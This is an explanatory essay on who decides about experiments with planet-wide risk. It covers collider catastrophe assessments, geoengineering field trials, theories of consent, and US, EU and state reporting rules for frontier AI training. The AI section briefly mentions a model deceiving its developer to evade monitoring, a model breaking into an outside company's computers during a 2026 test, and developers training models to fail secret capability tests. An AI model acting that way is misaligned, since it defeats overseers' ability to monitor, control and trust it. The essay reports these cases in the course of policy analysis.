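Virologists and their critics agreed that an escaped bird flu could kill people, but disagreed about how likely an escape was. With particle colliders, most physicists thought the hazard did not exist, but if they were wrong, a collision might destroy the Earth, and nobody could move out of range. A collider accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. Two colliders caused public alarm. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island, New York, started in 2000 and made its last collisions on 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a bigger machine at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, started in 2008.

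### The feared outcomes

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner, a reader who worried that RHIC might create a black hole. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that it could not. He added that it might conceivably make particles called strangelets, though he thought a disaster "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a legal study of the controversy, describes how this attempt at reassurance prompted a wave of questions from the press. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

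Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three possible disasters in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. In one, a tiny black hole might sink into the Earth and swallow it. In another, a violent collision might disturb empty space itself, which some theories treat as only temporarily stable, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The reviewers gave strangelets the most attention. Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, and a strangelet would also contain many of a third kind, called strange quarks. A negatively charged strangelet would attract atomic nuclei, which are positive, and might convert them into more of itself until the Earth was a ball about 100 metres in radius. This could happen only if strange matter were stable, small lumps lasted long enough to do harm, their most stable form were negatively charged, and a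 collision produced such a lump. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely.

### The argument from cosmic rays

Similar collisions occur constantly in nature, as cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the Earth, the Moon and one another. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's had taken place close enough for their effects to have reached us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. If such collisions could destroy empty space, one of the earlier ones should have done so.

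The argument is harder to apply to strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, anything it produces keeps moving very fast and may break up before it stops. RHIC's beams met head-on, so a strangelet might have come out almost at rest and survived. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars and eventually make the stars explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance of making a dangerous strangelet had to be below about 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision.

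### What a bound of 2 in 100 million allows

Dar and colleagues did not print a total for the whole experiment, but their figures give one. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year for ten years:

10⁻¹⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10 = 2 × 10⁻⁸

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge University, multiplied a catastrophe risk of 2 in 100 million by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He did the same with the bounds that the Brookhaven reviewers had derived from the survival of the Moon.

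| Bound on the risk over ten years | Highest chance it allows | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven review, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Brookhaven review, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| The same, in the review's first version | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |

These are upper limits rather than estimates, and Kent stressed that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. He was asking whether the astronomical evidence would be reassuring enough on its own. As a test, he asked whether anyone would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. He thought not, and argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the same expected number of lives.

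Kent also found mistakes in how the physicists had described their results. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their bound allows an average of one dangerous strangelet in that time, which would mean a 63% chance of at least one. The first version of the Brookhaven review called a bound of about 1 in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error". The revised review dropped the phrase after Kent objected, and does not attempt to say what risk is acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. He knew of no effort to seek approval again, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected text.

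Kent used British rules on nuclear waste to show how small a risk would have to be. The rules aimed to keep the yearly chance of serious harm to a small group of people below one in a million. Scaling up from about five deaths to 6 billion gives a limit of roughly 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years would make the limit ten million times stricter, though Kent admitted that this step is controversial.

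### The physicists' reply

Alvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN authors, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. This is a weak answer, because multiplying a probability by a death toll is an ordinary step in risk analysis, and Lipsitch and Inglesby used the same method for laboratory pandemics.

Jaffe and colleagues gave a better reply in their revised review. They argued that several independent and well-supported pieces of physics would all have to be wrong before RHIC could make a dangerous strangelet, so their case did not depend on the astronomical bounds. They also argued that the assumptions that weaken the bounds do not make strangelets more likely. Someone who accepts this can agree with all of Kent's arithmetic and still think RHIC was safe. But Kent was attacking the first reports' claim that the bounds were sufficient reassurance.

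Some people at both laboratories also discussed an "asteroid test", which would accept a man-made risk if it was smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. The main bound of Dar and colleagues works out at two in a billion a year, so it narrowly fails even this test. Kent rejected the comparison, arguing that the fact that everybody dies eventually would not excuse a factory that killed 10,000 people a year.

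*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines a further problem with relying on theory, using the LHC as its test case. An expert's probability holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its reasoning contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be one in a million. The possible flaw then doubles the total risk to about two in a billion. Readers may therefore learn little from a very small probability in a safety report unless it rests on several arguments that could not all fail for the same reason.

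### How the safety case changed, and improved

The history of the arguments about black holes shows that this worry was reasonable. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions that make gravity stronger at very short distances. CERN reviewers answered in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate at once through *Hawking radiation*, a process that most physicists accepted but nobody had observed directly. Some theorists then questioned whether evaporation was certain. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, sees a pattern of confident conclusions followed by new arguments for the same conclusion, and suspects that the researchers wanted a particular result.

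The last of those arguments was much stronger, however, because it did not depend on Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assumed that the black holes would be stable. Electrically charged black holes made by cosmic rays would slow down and stop inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival shows that they are harmless. Neutral ones made by cosmic rays might pass straight through, while some made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay.

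Giddings and Mangano assessed the risk from neutral black holes by dividing the theories according to the distance over which gravity is unusually strong. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a black hole would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes produced by cosmic rays would have been trapped in dense white dwarfs and neutron stars, and would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case is left between them.

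The case against strangelets also improved. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) used measurements from RHIC, which had found no strangelets of any kind. The particles RHIC produced matched those expected from a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees, and the review compared making a strangelet to making an ice cube in a furnace. The LHC would be at least as hot, with its matter spread more thinly, so it should be even less likely to make one. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are similar to the iron nuclei that hit the Moon, and the results supported assumptions behind the lunar argument that had been guesses in 1999.

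RHIC's 25 years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, since nobody would be alive to report one. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, raised this objection to any argument from the Earth's survival. It matters most for vacuum decay, a change in empty space that would spread at light speed and kill observers before they could see it. Other kinds of catastrophe would leave destroyed stars and planets that we could see. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct for this bias by using the Earth's formation date, and put the risk from accelerators below 1 in 10¹² a year. Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, replied that their formula wrongly assumed catastrophes could sterilise a planet before it existed.

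### Who judged the risk, and who could object

Most of the reviewers were physicists with some connection to the work. Brookhaven's director chose the first panel, and one member, Wit Busza, led an experiment at RHIC. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that the CERN authors who called RHIC safe belonged to a rival laboratory that could have gained from a delay. However, CERN was planning similar collisions and would have faced the same fears. Johnson writes that all five members of CERN's 2008 panel came from its own theory division, but the panel's report lists four from CERN and one from an institute in Moscow.

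John Ellis, one of the four, told Cartlidge (2010, *Law and the end of the world*) that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", though the public had a right to expect CERN to defend its safety case. CERN's spokesman pointed out that a committee of outside scientists had endorsed the 2008 review, that it had been peer reviewed, and that delegates of 20 member states had to approve the laboratory's work. This is more scrutiny than Chicago's first reactor received, but all the reviewers were physicists. Kent wanted general agreement in advance on an acceptable risk, and an assessment by experts with no stake in the experiment before the machine was built. Both colliders were finished or under construction when their reviews began, so a finding of danger would have meant abandoning an expensive machine.

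Opponents went to court and lost every time, usually without a ruling on the science. Wagner sued over RHIC in California, where judges said they had no authority over a laboratory in New York. A Swiss case against the LHC failed because treaties protect CERN from lawsuits. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the European Court of Human Rights refused to stop the launch but had yet to decide whether the collider violated the right to life. The federal district court in Hawaii dismissed another suit by Wagner in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), about two weeks after the LHC was switched on. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), finding the fear speculative and adding that the US government, only an observer at CERN, could not have prevented "the alleged injury, destruction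 of the earth".

Germany's constitutional court came closest to the question of consent. A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to make CERN limit the collider's energy. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) held that the state may take part in an experiment only if current science practically rules out an apocalyptic outcome. It said that all citizens of a technological society have to bear any remaining doubt, though it did not claim that they had agreed to this. It also held that the government must gather evidence and weigh it responsibly, but that judges should not settle scientific disputes. The court declined to hear the woman's complaint because she had not explained coherently how the disaster would happen. Germany had a vote on CERN's council, but most of the people whom a black hole would have killed lived in countries without one.

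### Small trials of a planet-wide technology

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. Doing this on a large scale would affect everyone, but the outdoor trials scientists have proposed so far are tiny. They raise a different problem from the colliders, because people who accept the risk of a trial may still object to the large-scale cooling it prepares for.

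A Harvard project called SCoPEx planned to release up to 2 kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. Its first flight, planned for 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, was meant to test the equipment without releasing anything. In February 2021 the Saami Council, a federation of Indigenous Saami organisations, and several Swedish environmental groups objected in writing that the researchers had arranged the flight without talking to the Saami or to Swedish society, and that the technology itself was too dangerous to develop. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, cancelled the flight that March. The project's own advisory committee also recommended waiting until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without releasing any dust.

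The following month, University of Washington researchers began spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that serves as a museum in Alameda, California. Fine salt particles might one day be used to brighten clouds over the ocean, but this test only measured how well the sprayer worked. The *New York Times* reported on the first day's spraying, and city officials said they learned of the experiment from the news coverage. They ordered a halt in May. The city's consultants found no measurable health risk to residents, but in June the council voted unanimously against letting the work resume.

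The researchers had started without telling the body that owned the site, and had given it little reason to trust them about the next stage. This helps explain the council's vote, which would look irrational if health were the only issue. Citing emails and other documents, E&E News reported in 2025 that the team had already been discussing a later test over about 10,000 square kilometres of ocean. Advanced Genetic Sciences had made a similar mistake with its bacterial spray in Monterey County.

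Tennessee banned geoengineering outright in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana did the same in 2025. Florida's law makes it a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. The bans apply at any scale, from releasing a kilogram of salt to a programme to cool the planet, so they also prevent the small tests that might reveal a danger. Some supporters were campaigning against "chemtrails", the subject of a conspiracy theory about aircraft exhaust, and few legislators were responding to an actual experiment.

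In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder, announced £56.8 million for climate cooling research, including a few small outdoor experiments. One project would expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere and bring the dust back down. Before each outdoor experiment, the researchers must publish an environmental assessment and consult people living nearby, who have no veto. These requirements would have met the Saami Council's complaint about procedure but not its objection to the technology.

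### Technology as an experiment on society

In *Ethics in Engineering* (1983), the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger argued that every engineering project is an experiment on the people it affects, because designers work with incomplete knowledge and learn from what happens once a design is in use. Unlike a drug trial, the project usually has no control group, and its subjects may not know they are in it.

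Martin and Schinzinger therefore wanted to extend informed consent to these subjects, who should receive the information a reasonable person would want. When nobody can identify each subject, they argued, developers should spread the information widely, and a group that shares the subjects' interests and exposure to the risk should consent on their behalf. Cambridge's 1976 review board came close to this. CERN's panels did not, because their members shared the public's exposure but had very different interests.

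Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher, thought that calling all engineering an experiment was too broad. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he limited the term to technologies with so little operating experience that nobody can yet judge their risks and benefits. He proposed 16 conditions for such experiments, adapted from medical ethics. Some concern safety. Experimenters should have no other reasonable way to learn the same thing, and they should contain the hazard, scale up gradually, watch for harm and be able to stop. Others concern the people exposed, who should be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw from it. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, and its hazards and benefits should be shared fairly.

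Van de Poel's conditions explain what was wrong at Alameda better than a health assessment does. The spraying was small, easy to stop and almost certainly harmless, but the researchers had neither informed the residents nor obtained approval from their council. CERN, by contrast, published its safety case for the LHC and had its member states' approval, but nobody could opt out of the risk, and scaling up gradually gives no protection if the first harmful collision would destroy the planet. Van de Poel accepts that conditions can conflict and must be weighed against one another. This makes the list usable, but it also lets a developer excuse failing an important condition by citing a dozen others that it meets.

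### Why unanimity forbids nearly everything

Requiring every person's consent would create the individual vetoes that Steel warned about, and van de Poel did not require it. Alameda has about 78,000 residents. If each had a 99.99% chance of agreeing to the salt spray, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 1 in 2,400. For the whole world it would be effectively zero, even for something everyone ought to welcome. Children and future generations also cannot give consent.

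A veto also gives people a reason to hold out for payment. Requiring unanimous consent for action but not for inaction favours the status quo, and refusing consent may put others at risk. If geoengineering could prevent dangerous warming, someone who blocks all research on it exposes people in hot countries to a risk they have not consented to.

Philosophers have proposed several substitutes. Applied to the cases above, they give different answers:

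| Test | RHIC and the LHC | Harvard's balloon | Alameda's salt spray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's consent | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Hypothetical consent | Allowed, if the physics is sound | Unclear | Allowed |
| Elected bodies | LHC allowed by member states | Undecided, as no elected body voted | Stopped |
| Compensation | No use in a catastrophe | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fair exchange of risks | Probably allowed | Stopped until the Saami had a say | Allowed, with notice |

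### Imagined agreement and elected bodies

Under *hypothetical consent*, an experiment is acceptable if reasonable, well-informed people would agree to it if asked. The salt spray would have met this standard, given the consultants' findings, and so would the LHC after the 2008 reviews. Whether RHIC would have met it in 1999 depends on the safety argument. A reasonable person might have consented because of the theory, but hardly because of a statement that the risk was below 1 in 10,000.

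The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". A more practical problem is that the experimenters are usually the ones who imagine what the public would accept. A physicist who considers a review a foregone conclusion will easily suppose that everyone else would agree. Harvard's balloon experiment shows the limit of this method, because the Saami Council was informed and still refused, even though the first flight would have released nothing. Overriding that refusal would mean calling the council's members unreasonable for caring about where the research was heading.

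Elected bodies make actual decisions. Alameda's council stopped the spraying, and CERN's member governments approved the LHC. A council can also refuse for reasons that a risk assessment leaves out. But an elected body represents only the people within its borders, and its decisions can affect people outside them. Alameda's council was well placed to decide about salt drifting over Alameda, but it had no special claim to decide whether the world should study cloud brightening. CERN's members accepted a risk for billions of people who could not vote them out. A majority can also impose the danger on a minority within the same borders, as Americans did to the people downwind of the Nevada tests.

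No existing body can consent for everyone. The United Nations comes nearest, but its members include unelected governments, and requiring all of them to agree would let any one government block an experiment, much as requiring everyone's consent would let any one person block it. Any vote on an experiment that could endanger the whole world will always leave out too many of the people at risk, so such decisions have to rely more on published evidence and on reviewers with no stake in the experiment.

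### Compensation and fair exchange

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered letting people impose some risks on others if they compensate those they harm. This suits local damage that money can repair. The rule would have let a well-insured university spray salt in Alameda, and probably fly its balloon. But payment would not have answered the Saami Council, which was not asking for money.

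Compensation after the fact cannot work for colliders, because a catastrophe would leave nobody to pay or be paid. Experimenters could instead pay for the risk in advance. At $10 million a life, close to the figure US agencies use, they would owe $1.2 billion for Kent's 120 expected deaths and $600 billion under the most cautious Brookhaven bound. If the physicists' theory is right, they should owe nothing. The dispute was entirely about which risk estimate to use, and requiring payment in advance does not settle that.

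In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden. He considers an exposure acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed, not just society as a whole. Drivers, for instance, endanger one another, but each gains from being able to drive.

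This test applies most clearly to the older secret experiments. It would have ruled out the Green Run, since families near Hanford bore a risk for the Air Force's benefit, gained nothing lasting and could not question the exchange. Colliders do better because any danger would fall equally on everyone, including the physicists, and anyone may use the resulting knowledge. But a farmer who never hears of the Higgs boson, the particle discovered at the LHC in 2012, gains very little from the discovery, so the exchange is fair only if the risk is close to zero, and Kent's question about how small it must be still needs an answer.

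For geoengineering, the outcome depends on who controls the next step. A town that hosts a harmless test can reasonably expect other towns to host theirs, and everyone may benefit from knowing whether the technology works. The Saami had no such assurance in 2021. Their region is warming quickly and they might gain from a cooler climate, but people at a university in Massachusetts were deciding what to study, and perhaps one day what to deploy.

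## What AI developers must report about training runs, 2023 to 2026

People around Geneva could see that CERN was building a collider, though few had any say in it, but a company can train a frontier AI model without its neighbours noticing, because a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its computers are doing. Until late 2023, governments usually learned of a powerful new model when its developer announced it. Since then, the United States, the European Union and three American states have created reporting rules, most of which depend on the amount of computation used in training.

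### Counting the computation

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Its great advantage for a regulator is that developers can calculate the figure before they train anything, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The usual estimate is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the words and parts of words in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only these *active* parameters.

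Suppose a company trains a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The European threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and the main American one is 10²⁶. This run passes the European threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens, or 8% of the way through, and the American one after 16.7 trillion, or 83%. If the company's computers sustain 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, the run takes about 35 days and passes the thresholds on the third and twenty-ninth days.

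The formula covers only the main run. Developers usually then train the model further, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers, and that computation counts toward the total under the state laws. A model that finished its main run at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore cross the American threshold weeks later.

### The American order of 2023

President Biden created the first of these duties by executive order on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, very large models with possible military or criminal uses. Companies had to describe any "ongoing or planned" training, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to report the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model could find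 software flaws or make biological weapons easier to obtain.

Until the department set its own criteria, the rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic codes of viruses, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to pass the main threshold in under 12 days.

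The Commerce Department could learn about a training run before it began, but it gained no power to stop one, and the reporting section did not require anyone to tell the public. The section also set no penalty, although the Defense Production Act, the law behind it, makes wilful refusal to comply a crime. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that would cover work planned for the next six months. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025.

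### Promises made in Seoul

In May 2024, while the order was still in force, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, quotes the main promises. The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "as appropriate, before and during training", to develop a model further only if they judged that the remaining risks would stay below set thresholds, and to be open about how they did this. They could withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit, but they were still expected to share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

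The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them. They named no regulator to notify and set no deadline for telling anyone about a particular run. A company could assess a planned run carefully, as it had promised, and still start it without telling anyone outside the company.

### Why the European notice can come before training

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a *systemic risk*, meaning that it could do harm on a large scale, if its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met".

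The second half of that rule makes notice before training possible. In the example, a company that waited until it crossed the threshold on the third day would have until about day 17, roughly halfway through the run, but a company that has reserved the computers and gathered 20 trillion tokens already knows that it will cross. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) therefore told developers to estimate their computation before the main run starts and, if the estimate is above the threshold, to notify the Commission within two weeks. A company that settled its plans 30 days before training would have to send the notice at least 16 days before training began. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking the total computation throughout the model's life.

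Under the guidelines, the notice contains little more than an estimate of the computation, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the company reached it. For the example, the estimate would be "1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP". The company has to state in the notice what it expects the model to do only if it wants to argue that the model is less capable than its size suggests. It cannot avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats these as ways of managing a systemic risk rather than proof that none exists.

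The classification has larger effects than the notice. The developer must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, which in the Commission's view begins when the main training run starts. It must also secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets, so the public should eventually learn which models qualify, but Article 52 sets no deadline for adding a model to the list.

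These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Developers of models already on sale when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

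Those powers are much stronger than anything the Commerce Department had under the 2023 order, but they depend on the European market. The Commission could block a model's sale in Europe, but it would struggle to stop a training run in Texas, and it is less clear what it could do about a model never offered in Europe.

### Three state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to publish a safety plan, with sensitive parts removed, before they began to train a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year he signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which instead requires developers to publish their main report when they release a model.

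Under SB 53, a company becomes a *frontier developer* when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. It does not have to notify anyone when training starts. Its first public duty for that model is to publish a report on the model's uses and restrictions, no later than release. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize their assessments of *catastrophic risk* in that report. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. These larger developers must also publish a general framework that explains how they manage such risks, including when they use models internally.

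California may learn about the risks of a model before the public does. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A company could therefore use a model internally for weeks before the state received anything about it. The law exempts these summaries and reports of serious incidents from public records requests, so Californians cannot obtain them. Starting in 2027, the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents.

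California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring can count without an injury, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. When a model breaks into an outside company's computers during a test, as happened in 2026, the developer might not have to report it if nobody was hurt. In *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, but they also write that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

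New York and Illinois copied much of California's law and set shorter deadlines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, dates the final version of New York's act to March 2026. Illinois followed on 6 July, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
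| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and, for incidents, the attorney general |
| Company registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Deadline for a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

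All three also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

New York's registration rule requires large developers to identify themselves, but not to give advance notice of training runs. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the statement to list the company's names and addresses, its main owners and the people whom officials should contact. The statement need not mention any model, so a registered company can start a new run without filing anything, as long as those details stay the same.

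New York fines developers $1,000 a day for failing to register. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. New York's larger penalties are also modest compared with the EU's. A developer with €20 billion in yearly turnover could owe the EU €600 million for a serious breach, but no more than $3 million for a single violation in New York.

Unlike the other two laws, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028, to check whether they followed its rules on frameworks and risk reports. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, and the company must publish the auditor's report with sensitive parts removed. The public will therefore be able to learn whether a company kept its promises, though usually long after the training run.

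### The federal framework that few people have read

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the order asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine certain models before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for up to 90 days. Trump had reportedly objected that the draft would put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese rivals.

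The order covers models based on their hacking ability rather than the compute used to train them. Officials will measure that ability through a "classified benchmarking process" (quoted in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*). This tracks the danger more closely than a compute threshold does, because better training methods can produce a model that is good at hacking from a smaller run. But the order gives no warning of training, since officials need a working model to test.

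Taking part is voluntary, and the order sets no penalty for declining. Several companies had already agreed in May to give a Commerce Department centre early access to their models, according to the consultancy EY. The Congressional Research Service warns that the system would have gaps if major developers refused, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days were too short to find the risks.

Refusing may be harder than the word "voluntary" suggests. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, calls this a licensing system in practice. If that is right, the government has close to a veto over releases, although the order disclaims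 one.

Officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews on 1 August but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House showed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the administration to release it. They argued that secrecy helped the largest companies, which could plan around rules their competitors had never seen. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

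The government has good reason to keep the hacking tests secret. A developer that had seen a test could train a model to fail it, and a list of the hardest tasks might give attackers ideas. Those reasons don't justify keeping the procedure secret, including who reviews a model, what happens if the reviewers find a danger, and whether they can ask for a delay. The White House has informed some of the companies under review but not the people the review is meant to protect, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its advisers' letter about Fermi 1.

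### The example run under each law

The timetable for the 35-day run shows how little anyone outside the company would have to know while it was under way.

| Stage | European Union | California | New York and Illinois, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company settles its plan | Notice to the Commission within two weeks | Nothing | Nothing about the run |
| Training starts | Duty to manage risks begins | Company counts as a frontier developer, but owes no notice | Company registration must be current |
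| Day 3: 10²⁵ FLOP | Two-week clock starts, if the company had not foreseen crossing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Day 29: 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing new | Nothing | Nothing |
| Staff start using the model | Risk management continues | Confidential risk summary, normally every three months | Confidential risk summary, normally every three months |
| Release | Public summary of the training data | Public report on the model | Public report on the model |

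The table assumes a large developer that sells in all these places. The federal framework would apply about a month before release if the model could hack well enough to qualify and the company took part. Under the 2023 order, the Commerce Department might also have learned of the plan before training, but no federal rule has required such notice since January 2025.

The government bodies informed first have different powers. The Commission can ask questions and prepare to evaluate the model. California's emergency office can read a summary, but SB 53 gives it no power to halt training or release. The public can read a company's general framework for handling frontier models, but usually cannot tell whether a training run is taking place.

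### What companies could share before training

METR argued in January 2025 that this timing is wrong for powerful models. Governments already expect people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology to have strong security long before anyone deploys a product, and METR wanted the same for AI that could automate research or help design biological weapons. It asked companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous abilities before many employees use it.

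METR accepted that companies should not publish everything. It conceded that hiding a model's existence gives some protection against thieves, and compared disclosure to reporting software flaws, which researchers often keep quiet until someone can fix them. At a minimum, it wanted companies to publish their rules for deciding when to train larger models, let independent experts check them and protect employees who speak up. The state laws now require some of this, including the frameworks and some whistleblower protection, but not a forecast before each run.

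Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University, listed eight items that a notice before training might contain. For each, he considered who could use it and what might go wrong if a company made it public.

| Information | What it could be used for | Main objection to publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Testers and public services can prepare | Rivals learn release plans |
| Expected computation | Shows which legal thresholds apply | Rivals learn about costs |
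| Description of the training data | Biological data may point to biological abilities | Data can be valuable, or the subject of a copyright suit |
| Expected abilities and risk levels | Governments can prepare for new dangers | Rivals learn how good the model will be |
| Plans for monitoring the run | Outsiders can check that someone is watching for surprises | Details may expose weak points |
| Location, owner, size and power source of the computers | Governments can help protect them | Attackers learn where to aim |
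| Security measures | Governments can see where a company needs help | Attackers learn how to get in |
| Who will test the model, and for how long | Outsiders can judge whether the testing is serious | Very little |

Several of these figures can be checked against one another. If a company reported the same number of computers and total computation as in the example, but a run of 100 days instead of 35, an official could ask what the machines would be doing for the other 65 days. The extra time might be for repairs or experiments, but a regulator that received only the total computation would have no reason to ask about it.

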